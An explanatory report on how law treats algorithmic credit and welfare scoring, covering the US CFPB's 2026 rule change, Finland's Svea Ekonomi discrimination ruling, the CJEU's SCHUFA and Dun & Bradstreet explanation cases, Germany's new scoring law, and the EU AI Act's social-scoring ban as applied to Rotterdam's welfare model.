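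The monitor then looked for a *less discriminatory alternative*, a model that would meet the lender's needs about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Such models can exist because there are usually many ways to combine the same data into predictions of similar quality. An analyst can drop a variable, change the weights, or have the software search for accurate predictions that also keep the gap small. The analyst then compares each version with the current model on applicants whose data wasn't used to build either one.

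Suppose she finds the following alternative. The ratio is the approval rate for Black applicants divided by the rate for white applicants.

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio | Borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50% | 35% | 0.70 | 5.0% |
| Alternative | 50% | 41% | 0.82 | 5.1% |

The alternative model would approve six more of every 100 Black applicants and no fewer white ones. The lender would have ten more defaults for every 10,000 borrowers, an increase of 0.1 percentage points. But that difference could be due to chance, because if the lender rebuilt its current model from a different sample of past customers, the default rate might come out at 4.9 or 5.2 percent.

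Upstart and the monitor reached an impasse over how to decide whether an alternative model performed as well as the existing one. The monitor favored treating two models as comparable if the difference in their performance fell within the range of statistical uncertainty. One could reasonably object that the best estimate still shows the alternative losing money, and that small losses could add up if a lender accepted one every time it updated its model. But a lender that rejects every alternative with a slightly worse estimate will often keep a large racial gap for a gain that may not exist.

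A lender can defend its use of a variable by showing that it predicts repayment, but that defense is weaker if other information would work about as well and divide people less by race. A college's default rate, for example, may predict repayment and still be unnecessary if the lender has such an alternative. Whether that matters legally depends on whether the law requires lenders to look for alternatives.

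### The federal rule after 2026

For almost fifty years, federal rules gave lenders a reason to look for less discriminatory ways to judge borrowers. Under Regulation B's "effects test" for indirect discrimination, it mattered whether a lender could have used "less disparate" means, as Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* describes.

In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to abolish the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and issued the final rule unchanged in April 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the rule took effect on July 21. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau has also stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement.

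In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues mainly from the Act's wording. The Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. It has no phrase about consequences like the one in the Fair Housing Act, which also makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of someone's race. The Supreme Court relied on that phrase in 2015 when it held that the Fair Housing Act covers indirect discrimination.

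Defenders of the old rule point to the Act's legislative history. A Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" as well as the motives. The Federal Reserve adopted the effects test the next year because of such statements. Some lower courts have accepted the test, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. The history is good evidence of what lawmakers intended, though the present Court usually gives more weight to the text of the law.

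The bureau also argued that the effects test might push lenders to consider race to avoid unequal results, and might deter them from trying new methods. The first concern has some basis, since an analyst needs people's actual or estimated race to measure a gap. But she can use it to compare two models without giving either model an applicant's race. As for new methods, Upstart developed its model while the effects test was in force.

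Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, including when a lender uses a proxy. *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, agrees with the bureau that the Act covers only intentional discrimination. But it adds that a lender breaks the law if it chooses a neutral trait because it expects the trait to correlate with race. In 2018, the office had advised that the broader reading was reasonable. It now says it was answering a different question, because courts then deferred to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws.

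Under the new rule, a lender may use a college's default rate because it predicts repayment, even if this disadvantages Black applicants and a fairer model would work equally well. It may not use the rate in order to exclude Black applicants. This distinction is hard to apply to software that picks its own variables, because the software has no motive and its developers may not know why a variable helps. The new rule also gives lenders less reason to test for racial gaps, since a lender that finds one and does nothing might create evidence against itself.

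The National Fair Housing Alliance, which had earlier sued Facebook over housing ads, and three other organizations challenged the rule in court in May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor notes in *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) that two of the plaintiffs are companies that sell statistical analysis or software, so they may also have business at stake. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The last briefs are due on January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau.

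In another case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has already urged a federal appeals court to accept the same argument, that the Act does not cover indirect discrimination. That August, the court upheld a ruling for the lender on an indirect discrimination claim, according to the Chamber's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026). The Chamber does not say in its summary that the court adopted the Chamber's reading of the Act.

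Borrowers' protection now depends more on their type of loan and the state they live in. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders not to abandon tests for unequal effects, because indirect discrimination is still illegal under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages but not credit cards or ordinary student loans, so people with those loans must rely mainly on state law.

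State law can fill part of the gap, as in Massachusetts. Campbell accused Earnest of violating the federal credit law, but she also argued that the company's use of the default rate was unfair and deceptive under state law, a claim that does not depend on the effects test in Regulation B. Earnest must continue the annual tests it agreed to, whatever happens to the federal rule.

Lenders must still explain a refusal after the 2026 changes, so a lender that turns Carl down because of his college must tell him so. But he may have no legal way to challenge the reason unless a state law helps him or he can show that the lender meant to discriminate.

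## The Finnish loan refusal based on sex, language, age and address

In July 2015 a man in Finland tried to buy building materials on credit from an online shop, but Svea Ekonomi, a Swedish finance company, refused him. He was in his thirties, spoke Finnish as his first language and lived in a sparsely populated rural area. Unlike an American borrower, he received no letter listing the reasons. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him it did not have to justify its decision. It then said it had relied on a statistical rating from a scoring service that did not consider each applicant's own creditworthiness, and conceded this might seem unfair to him.

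He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, an official who investigates such cases. In February 2017 the news site MTV Uutiset reported that, according to the ombudsman, Svea had relied entirely on payment statistics for the applicant's area. Pasi Väre, Svea's country manager, denied this, saying that the company always assessed applicants individually and might have explained the refusal badly. Väre was right that the address alone had not decided the matter, but Svea had never asked the man about his income.

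### How the points worked

Svea consulted its own records, a credit file that lists people's payment defaults, and a score from an outside provider. The man had no defaults in either set of records, so Svea refused the loan because of the score, which depended on his sex, age, first language and place of residence.

The scoring system gave applicants fewer points for belonging to groups in which a higher percentage of people had a poor credit history. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than members of the country's Swedish-speaking minority. The table illustrates this with invented points for a lender that requires a total of 60.

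| Applicant | Sex | Language | Age | Address | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 12 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 57 | Refused |
| A woman, otherwise identical | 17 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 62 | Approved |
| A Swedish speaker, otherwise identical | 12 | 19 | 15 | 16 | 62 | Approved |

The results in the last column match the real case. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish.

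Svea had already checked this man's credit record and found nothing wrong. It was counting other people's missed payments against him, as American Express did when it cut Kevin Johnson's credit limit.

Svea had a reason to want more information, because a file that lists only defaults doesn't distinguish a person who has repaid ten loans from one who has never borrowed. An online purchase also leaves little time for detailed checks, but the company could have asked about the applicant's income before considering his first language.

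### The tribunal's reasoning

The ombudsman tried to settle the dispute and, when that failed, took it to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The tribunal ruled against Svea in March 2018. It applied two laws because the *Non-discrimination Act* (Ministry of Justice, Finland, 2014) leaves sex discrimination to a separate act.

*Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait itself. Svea's scoring was direct discrimination because it deducted points for being a man or speaking Finnish. *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, describes the finding as "direct multiple discrimination", meaning that several protected traits contributed. Without the idea of multiple discrimination, Svea could have answered a complaint about sex by pointing to men it had approved, and a complaint about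 language by pointing to Finnish speakers it had approved.

*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) quotes the decision at length. Svea argued that Finnish law permits different treatment if it is based on legislation, has an acceptable aim and uses proportionate means. The tribunal accepted that lenders are in business to make a profit and that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim with a basis in law.

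The tribunal did not accept that Svea had carried out such a check. It wrote that assessing creditworthiness "means expressly the assessment of an individual's credit behaviour", along with the person's credit history, income and assets. A lender could not instead rely solely on models built from "the behaviour and characteristics of others". Svea should have looked at facts such as the man's income, spending, debts and assets, any guarantees he had given, and whether his job was permanent.

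The tribunal also considered whether Svea could justify using each trait:

- **Sex.** EU law prohibits its use as an actuarial factor in financial services, so it did not matter whether sex predicted repayment.
- **First language.** Scoring people by language separates them along ethnic lines, and the tribunal saw no compelling reason for it.
- **Place of residence.** Svea had offered no evidence that general data about an area shows whether one of its residents can repay.
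- **Age.** It might be relevant for young people with little credit history, but Svea had not shown that it was relevant here.

The objection to using sex is stronger than the objection to using an address. A lender may not use sex however well it predicts default, but a lender with better evidence might still persuade a tribunal to allow some use of an address. Some areas are poorer than others, so an address gives some information about a person's ability to pay. AlgorithmWatch reports a broader finding that nobody's ability to pay can be deduced from where they live, even with statistics, which is too strong.

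An individual check can also protect borrowers from loans they cannot afford. A 2024 judgment by Kammarrätten i Stockholm, a Swedish administrative appeal court, contains the point that predicting whether a consumer will probably repay, as a score does, is different from assessing whether the consumer has the means to. For instance, someone might repay on time by borrowing elsewhere. Finansinspektionen, Sweden's financial supervisor, had already imposed a penalty of 45 million kronor on Svea's successor, Svea Bank, over its consumer credit checks (*Anmärkning och sanktionsavgift*, 2022).

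The Finnish tribunal ordered Svea to stop the practice and set a fine of €100,000 if it failed to do so within six months. Väre objected that no outside body could define a lender's criteria. The objection is weak because discrimination law already limits whom a business may turn away.

His other complaint, that the whole industry used similar scores, had more merit. Equinet quotes the ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, as saying that other creditors were believed to do the same. She added that statistics and artificial intelligence often offer a quick and cheap solution, but that companies should not use them in a discriminatory way. She told MTV Uutiset that the problem was basing a decision mainly on protected traits. She did not object to lenders asking about sex.

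Svea said it would appeal but never did. The decision became final without a higher court reviewing the tribunal's reasoning.

### The separate order about an age limit

A different official, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman, also took action against Svea after another customer complained. According to GDPR Register, he was an 83-year-old man who was also buying building supplies. Svea told him by phone that he did not qualify for credit, then refused to give him his data or explain the decision.

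*The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a press release from the ombudsman's office published by the EDPB, describes the order. Svea had an upper age limit for credit, and no other factor could make up for being over it. Finnish speakers lost points in Svea's scoring, but being a woman could make up the loss. The ombudsman found that age alone does not indicate a person's solvency or willingness to pay, and that Svea's automated process had not considered applicants' finances.

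This order concerned personal data rather than equal treatment. The ombudsman classed Svea's online service as automated decision-making under EU data-protection law and ordered the company to change how it used personal data to assess applicants. Svea also had to tell the complainant how the system worked, what part it had played in the refusal and what the consequences were for him. The ombudsman also found Svea's general notices to applicants too vague. The company had until April 30, 2019, to report its changes and did not contest the order.

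### Whether the ruling reaches proxies

Svea's score was easy to challenge because it used protected traits openly. Anyone with the points table could change "man" to "woman", add up the total again and see the refusal become an approval. A lender that replaced sex and language with the shops people visit and the websites they read might still refuse mostly the same people, just as Facebook's modified audience tool could pick mostly men without a gender field.

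Sargeant and Magnusson set out British discrimination law in mathematical terms and apply it to the Finnish case because the two countries' laws are similar. They say the lender's legal position depends on how closely the proxy matches the trait. An *exact proxy* cannot be separated from the trait, and using one is still direct discrimination. British courts have treated a statutory retirement age that differed between men and women as an exact proxy for sex.

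Shopping habits are not an exact proxy for sex, because some men shop where mostly women do. The refused applicant would therefore have to claim indirect discrimination. He would need data on many applicants to show that the model puts men or Finnish speakers at a disadvantage. Even then, the lender could defend the model as a proportionate way to predict repayment, a defense British law generally doesn't allow for direct discrimination. A lender that replaces a trait such as sex with loose proxies can thus improve its legal position while refusing much the same people.

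The tribunal also faulted Svea for deciding solely from the behavior of others, an objection that would also apply to a model that used only shopping and browsing data. If the lender added income and debts, the decision would no longer rest solely on such data, but the passages that Sargeant and Magnusson quote do not settle how much weight the lender may then give to shopping and browsing. Even income predicts repayment only because of how other people with similar incomes behaved, which complicates any general argument for individual assessment.

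Sargeant and Magnusson propose a test that looks at a model's mistakes instead of its inputs. For each applicant, the mistake is:

error = estimated chance of default − true chance of default

The model has *conditional estimation parity* if, among people with the same legitimate features, the average error is the same whatever their protected traits:

E[error | protected traits, legitimate features] = E[error | legitimate features]

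Here E means the average, and the vertical bar means "among people with these". A feature is legitimate if it belongs in a correct model of the outcome, so its legitimacy depends on the purpose. A postcode is legitimate for flood insurance because it stands in for the terrain, but in university admissions it probably stands in for race or social class.

Suppose that Finnish and Swedish speakers with the same income and debts each have a 4 percent chance of defaulting. A model that estimates 6 percent for the Finnish speakers and 3 percent for the Swedish speakers has average errors of +2 and −1 percentage points, so it fails the test, whether it based those estimates on a language field or on the newspapers people read. The same model would pass if the true risks were 6 and 3 percent, because the test does not require equal predictions.

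Nobody can observe a person's true chance of default, only whether the person defaulted. Sargeant and Magnusson suggest that courts can fill this gap by reasoning about which differences are legitimate. In their reading, the Finnish tribunal concluded that there should be no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between the language groups. But a difference can exist even if a court decides that it should not count.

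AlgorithmWatch says that men default more often than women. If that is also true of men and women with the same finances, a model that ignores sex will underestimate men's risk and overestimate women's. It would fail the parity test because it followed the law. Sargeant and Magnusson avoid this result by treating the legal ban as a reason to leave sex out of the true model, but the ban does not change who repays. Their test is more useful for finding errors that no law requires, such as those caused by poor data about a minority.

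### Finnish lenders that had not checked

Eight years after the ruling, some lenders in Finland had never checked whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law. The country's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, reported this on April 8 in its *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026), which examined domestic credit institutions and selected foreign ones that offered unsecured consumer credit.

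FIN-FSA did not name these lenders or say how many there were, and a criterion that nobody has checked may still be lawful. But the review relied on the lenders' own answers, so it could not reveal how well the others had checked theirs. FIN-FSA told the lenders to correct the shortcomings.

The review also found progress on the worst feature of Svea's method. Every lender examined now used Finland's Positive Credit Register, which shows a consumer's existing loans and income over the past 12 months. The register lets even a lender at an online checkout look at an applicant's finances. All the lenders used the income data appropriately, but some still ignored how much the consumer already owed. Amendments due to take effect in November 2026 will also generally require lenders to give written reasons for a refusal if the applicant asks. Svea had first told its customer that he was not entitled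 to them.

In Estonia, a credit scoring company was still using sex to score people. Soolise võrdõiguslikkuse ja võrdse kohtlemise volinik's *Soo kui demograafilise tunnuse kasutamise lubatavus krediidiriski hindamisel* (2026), an opinion by the country's equality commissioner, describes a complaint from someone who had worked with the company's model and said that it gave women higher scores. The company confirmed that some of its models used sex and age, but said that both were statistically justified and made the models less likely to rate good borrowers as risky or risky borrowers as safe.

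The commissioner did not dispute the company's statistics, but concluded that the law does not allow lenders to distinguish between men and women when assessing creditworthiness. He asked them to stop using sex as an input.

The company had also argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. Svea, by contrast, had told its customer that the rating came from a scoring service. If both arguments held, an applicant could hold nobody responsible for the score. The Estonian commissioner rejected the company's argument because lenders use its scores, which therefore affect who can borrow.

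## The German and Austrian credit scores before the EU's top court

The Estonian company argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, had already rejected that defense in December 2023, in a case where SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had used it against a woman who wanted to know how it had scored her. In February 2025 the court ruled in an Austrian case on how much a scoring company must explain.

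### Two rights that depend on each other

Both cases concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies when three conditions hold:

- someone makes a decision about a person;
- the decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes *profiling*, or using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's reliability;
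- the decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, along with its significance and likely consequences for them. Companies must provide this information at least for decisions that fall under Article 22. A credit bureau whose scores are not decisions can therefore argue that it need not explain them.

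### Whether SCHUFA or the bank decides

The German dispute began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. This credit bureau predicts people's behavior from that of others with comparable characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. According to the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's state data-protection authority rejected her complaint in 2020, and she went to court.

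SCHUFA's defense had some basis, since a bank is free to lend to someone with a low score. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. The CJEU held that the word "decision" in the GDPR is broad enough to cover calculating someone's creditworthiness. SCHUFA's calculation was clearly profiling, and the CJEU relied on the German court's finding to conclude that the score significantly affects applicants. Producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

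The judges also wanted to close a gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. If Carl asked SCHUFA to explain his score, it would truthfully reply that it had decided nothing. If he then asked the bank, it would know the score but not how SCHUFA had calculated it, so it couldn't explain it either.

The court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score, which leaves a smaller gap. If a bank also gives real weight to Carl's income and savings, the score may not count as a decision, and he may have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA. He can't easily find out how his bank uses the score.

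Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this was the court's first interpretation of Article 22. The ruling threatened SCHUFA's scoring as well as its secrecy, because scores that count as decisions are illegal unless an exception applies. The German court thought only one national law could authorize them, and that law regulated how businesses use scores but not how bureaus create them. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether the law was adequate, and Germany has since replaced it.

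### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case (2025) began when a phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The company relied on an automated assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet, which had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. It said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, and that trade secrecy protected the rest.

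An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already met its obligations. CK sued again. The new court appointed an expert, who concluded that she should receive at least:

- the personal data that went into the score;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor;
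- the ranges within which the company treated different data alike, as it might treat everyone in their thirties.

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

The CJEU held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step achieves this. A company can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

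The words "actually applied" matter because Dun & Bradstreet seems to have given the phone company and CK opposite assessments. The ruling requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it reached the assessment that led to the refusal, as well as the favorable one it showed CK.

### An explanation that fails and one that passes

Suppose a phone company requires 500 points and a credit bureau gives Carl 430. This explanation would fail:

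> We calculated your score of 430 with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z is the weighted sum of the 64 variables in the attached table.

The formula might be accurate, but Carl can't tell from it which of the 64 variables hurt him. This explanation would probably pass:

> We gave you 430 points. We used your payment record, the age of your oldest bank account and how long you have lived at your address. Your record shows no missed payments, which raised your score. You moved four months ago, which lowered it by 90 points, because people who moved recently have missed payments more often. If you had lived at your address for two years, you would have scored 520.

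Carl now knows which data the bureau used and can check whether it has the right moving date. He also knows that without the recent move he would have got the phone.

The last sentence of the letter is a *counterfactual explanation*, which states how the result would have changed if some fact had been different. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, warn that a company can choose the counterfactuals that make the company look best. The bureau might also have deducted 100 points for Carl's postcode and left that out of the letter. Hiding the postcode would violate the ruling, since Carl has a right to know which data the bureau used, but he could not detect the omission without seeing the model.

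Langenbucher and Bauer also argue that the court overlooked how experts could use a formula. It is useless to Carl, but a statistician working for a consumer group could use it to test whether the bureau's letters are accurate. The ruling does not forbid companies to disclose a formula as well as an explanation, but it gives Carl no clear right to the formula. Langenbucher and Bauer propose that a neutral body, probably a public one, should have access to the model and write the explanations itself. This would remove the company's conflict of interest, though the body would need staff who could understand every bureau's model.

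### When a company claims a trade secret

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their models from competitors, and the CJEU accepted that the right to an explanation is not absolute. But a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a law, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

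The consumer-law commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) calls this a first step, because people still can't get the weights directly from a bureau that claims secrecy. The procedure can also be slow. CK won in the Austrian court more than five years before the CJEU ruled on what that victory entitled her to, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long.

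There should often be little to weigh because, as Langenbucher and Bauer point out, an explanation of one person's score usually reveals too little for anyone to reconstruct the whole model. A rival could try to collect thousands of such explanations, but Carl's letter alone poses only a small risk.

### SCHUFA publishes its criteria

SCHUFA has since disclosed far more than the court required. It introduced a new score on March 17, 2026, according to *The new SCHUFA score*, a customer guide from the bank BBVA. IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* reports that the previous method used 250 criteria. The new one uses twelve, each worth a certain number of points, and the total runs from 100 to 999. SCHUFA says people can add up the points themselves and that they see the same score as businesses. The basic score it previously sent consumers was not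 the one it showed businesses, according to the trade association BIIA.

SCHUFA attributes the redesign to changes in how people borrow and to a demand for transparency. The new score weakens the case for secrecy, because SCHUFA had called its factors and weights a trade secret but now publishes them and remains in business. However, the published factors and weights are for a new, simpler model, not the one SCHUFA used to score OQ.

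People who could see their points soon began to question them. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organizations, examines complaints that local advice centers received between March and May. One man had more than €300,000 in cash and no debts but scored only 695. Others objected that they had lost points for moving or for switching to a cheaper provider, and one asked, "What does my apartment have to do with my finances?"

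The federation selected striking cases and says they can't show how common such problems are. Some of the complaints misunderstand the score. As BBVA points out, the score predicts risk from past contracts and does not assess anyone's financial situation, so having €300,000 in savings won't necessarily raise it. But this limitation is also a good reason for lenders not to rely on the score alone.

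Many people complained that their rating had dropped when the system changed, although nothing in their lives had, and that SCHUFA answered their questions with generalities. SCHUFA could not explain a fall from "excellent" to "acceptable" by publishing the new criteria alone. It would have to compare the new model with the old one, which it never published.

According to the consumer-finance publisher Biallo (2026), SCHUFA says that age is not among its criteria. Yet one criterion is the age of a person's oldest credit card. This may well predict repayment, but it is also a proxy for the person's age, because a 22-year-old can't have held a card for 15 years. One 22-year-old man told an advice center that SCHUFA was treating ordinary facts of being young as risks.

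The points for long contracts can also conflict with the advice to shop around. Insurers and other companies often charge loyal customers more, and the usual remedy is to switch. Some people told the advice centers that they now felt pressure to stay with a provider to protect their score. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is working on solutions for people who change contracts.

### Germany's scoring law

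Germany's parliament passed a new scoring law on April 17, 2026, and it took effect on November 20. The law, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, creates the exception to Article 22 that SCHUFA had arguably lacked. In return, it restricts what may go into a score. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) bans the use of:

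- sensitive data as the GDPR defines them, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin;
- a person's age, sex or name;
- personal data from the use of social networks;
- payments into and out of bank accounts;
- address data.

A bureau must also be able to show, by a recognized statistical method, that the data it uses are relevant to the behavior it predicts. Germany now bars bureaus from using sex, age or address in such scores, all of which counted in the Finnish case.

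The earlier law had allowed address data as long as a score did not rest on them *exclusively*. The Bundestag's legal affairs committee explains in its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) that a bureau could evade this rule by adding one other fact to a score that depended almost entirely on the neighborhood. Bitkom (2026), which represents Germany's digital industry, objected to a ban without exceptions. The committee kept the ban but pointed out that shops may still use addresses to detect fraud.

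The bans apply only to specific inputs, so they have the same weakness as Facebook's modified audience tool. The law bars a bureau from using Carl's age but does not mention the age of his credit card. It also does not define address data, so it is unclear whether a bureau may still consider how long someone has lived at an address. SCHUFA's new score included that criterion at launch.

### Explanations and challenges under the new law

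A company that produces scores must now tell people, on request, which data and criteria it used, how it weighted the most influential ones, what scores it produced and who received them. The duty to reveal weights goes beyond what the CJEU clearly required. The company must also say how informative the person's score is, and the committee suggests it could use a *Gini coefficient* for this.

This number measures how well a score separates people who repay from people who do not. If borrowers who repaid are paired with borrowers who defaulted, and the score ranks the one who repaid higher in 80 percent of pairs, the coefficient is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. Random guesses would produce 0 and perfect predictions 1. The coefficient describes the whole model, so it would be the same for everyone scored. Carl would learn more from a sentence such as "Of every 100 people with your score, 93 paid on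 time." The committee's other suggestion, to compare a person's score with those of other parts of the population, is closer to this.

People also gain a right to contest a decision based on a score, give their own view and have a human decide. The committee expects about 20,000 challenges a year, an estimate it calls very rough. It assumed that people send credit bureaus 8 million requests for information, that 5 percent of these requests produce a report that is not entirely positive, and that people contest 5 percent of those reports. It allowed 15 minutes of staff time for each challenge, including collecting the data and drafting a reply, which is not much time to reconsider whether a score suits a particular person.

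This right applies to each company's own decisions. If a bank refuses Carl because of his SCHUFA score, he may have to challenge the score at SCHUFA and the refusal at the bank.

Members of the AfD, a right-wing opposition party, argued in the committee that people will consent to the use of banned data to get better terms. They may be right, because the law leaves the GDPR's exception for explicit consent in place. But the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and a borrower who has to agree in order to get a loan could argue that hers was not.

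In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 itself as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed wording, a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision instead. Lenders could then automate refusals more easily, so the right to ask for a human afterward would matter more.

### What Carl can do with an explanation

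An explanation is most useful when the data are wrong. If the bureau has the wrong moving date, Carl can have it corrected and gain 90 points. But getting a correction can be hard. One man told an advice center that SCHUFA would correct its record of how long he had lived at his address only if he paid for an official certificate of registration.

If the bureau has the date of his move right, Carl has little to dispute. It lowered his score because *other* people who had moved recently missed payments. He can't see their records, and his own good record doesn't disprove a claim about them. He could wait two years for a better score, but waiting wouldn't make him more trustworthy.

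The explanation may help people in general more than it helps Carl. Once a bureau publishes its criteria, consumer groups, regulators and lawmakers can debate whether a recent move or a new credit card should count at all, which they could not do with 250 secret criteria.

Carl's best chance of changing the result is probably a human review at the bank. An employee who looks at his salary and savings has evidence about him that the score lacks, and can decide he is a good risk despite his recent move. The Finnish tribunal expected a lender to consider such facts before refusing anyone. Under Article 22, Carl may get that review only after a refusal, and only if he knows to ask.

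## The EU ban on social scoring and Rotterdam's welfare score

EU data-protection law lets people question a score but leaves most scoring legal. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, goes further and bans *social scoring*. Article 5(1)(c) forbids using an AI system to rate people over time by their behavior or traits if the rating leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment out of proportion to what they did.

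Until 2021, Rotterdam, the second-largest city in the Netherlands, used a score to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. The ban came too late to affect the score, but the score is a good test of what the ban covers because the city gave reporters the model that produced it.

### What the ban covers

The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- someone sells, introduces or uses an AI system;
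- the system evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time";
- it relies on their social behavior, or on personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts;
- the score leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to people's behavior.

The ban took effect on February 2, 2025. Two days later, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its interpretation of each condition in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, so courts may interpret the ban differently.

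The Commission reads most of the conditions broadly. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Unfavorable treatment need not cause any damage, so an extra inspection is enough. The ban can apply even when a human makes the final decision, as long as the score plays a sufficiently important part in it. It can also apply when one organization produces the score and another uses it, as with SCHUFA and the banks. The main limit is the phrase about time, which the Commission takes to exclude a one-off rating based on data from a very specific context.

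The ban applies to companies as well as states. A violation can cost up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to SAIG's overview of the prohibited practices. Each member state decides whether and how much its own public authorities can be fined, so a city might face a smaller fine than a company, or none.

### Where the Commission draws the line

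The table pairs some of the Commission's examples.

| Purpose | Prohibited | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding welfare fraud | Using a spouse's nationality, or whether someone has an internet connection | Using lawfully collected data that matter for allocating the benefit |
| Lending | Using personal characteristics unrelated to the loan | Using income, expenses and other financial circumstances, within consumer-protection law |
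| Insurance | Setting life-insurance premiums from unrelated bank data on spending | Raising a driver's premium in proportion to the speeding that a device in the car records |
| Rewards and penalties | A city withdraws benefits from "less trustworthy" residents, counting late library books against them | A shop gives faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods, while others keep the standard process |

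Companies may also score customers for fraud if they use relevant data and respond proportionately. Targeted ads are generally allowed if they rely on relevant data, such as a person's preferences, and comply with other EU laws. The Commission makes an exception for targeting that leads to disproportionate treatment, such as exploitative and unfair price differences.

A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability and are likely to cause them significant harm. The Commission gives the example of a system that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in severe financial difficulty. American data brokers sold lists that would suit such a campaign, and US law had no comparable ban.

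Most of the examples depend on whether the data are relevant, which can mean two things. A person's savings are relevant to welfare fraud because the size of the benefit depends on them. An internet connection might be relevant only because people who have one cheat more or less often than people who don't. If a correlation were enough, the ban would have little effect, because software keeps the variables that help it predict fraud. The Commission seems to require more, since it objects to data with "no apparent connection" to fraud, but it doesn't say how obvious the connection must be.

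### How Rotterdam's model worked

In 2017, Rotterdam began scoring its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model it had built with help from the consulting firm Accenture. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the version the city used in 2020 and 2021. That version was trained on the records of people the city had already investigated, each labeled "fraud" or "no fraud". Recipients must report any change in their finances or living situation, and "fraud" loosely covered all kinds of violations.

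The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree checked up to nine conditions, such as whether the person was a woman, and assigned a value based on the results. Each new tree was built to correct the errors of the trees before it. The software added up the 500 values and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1.

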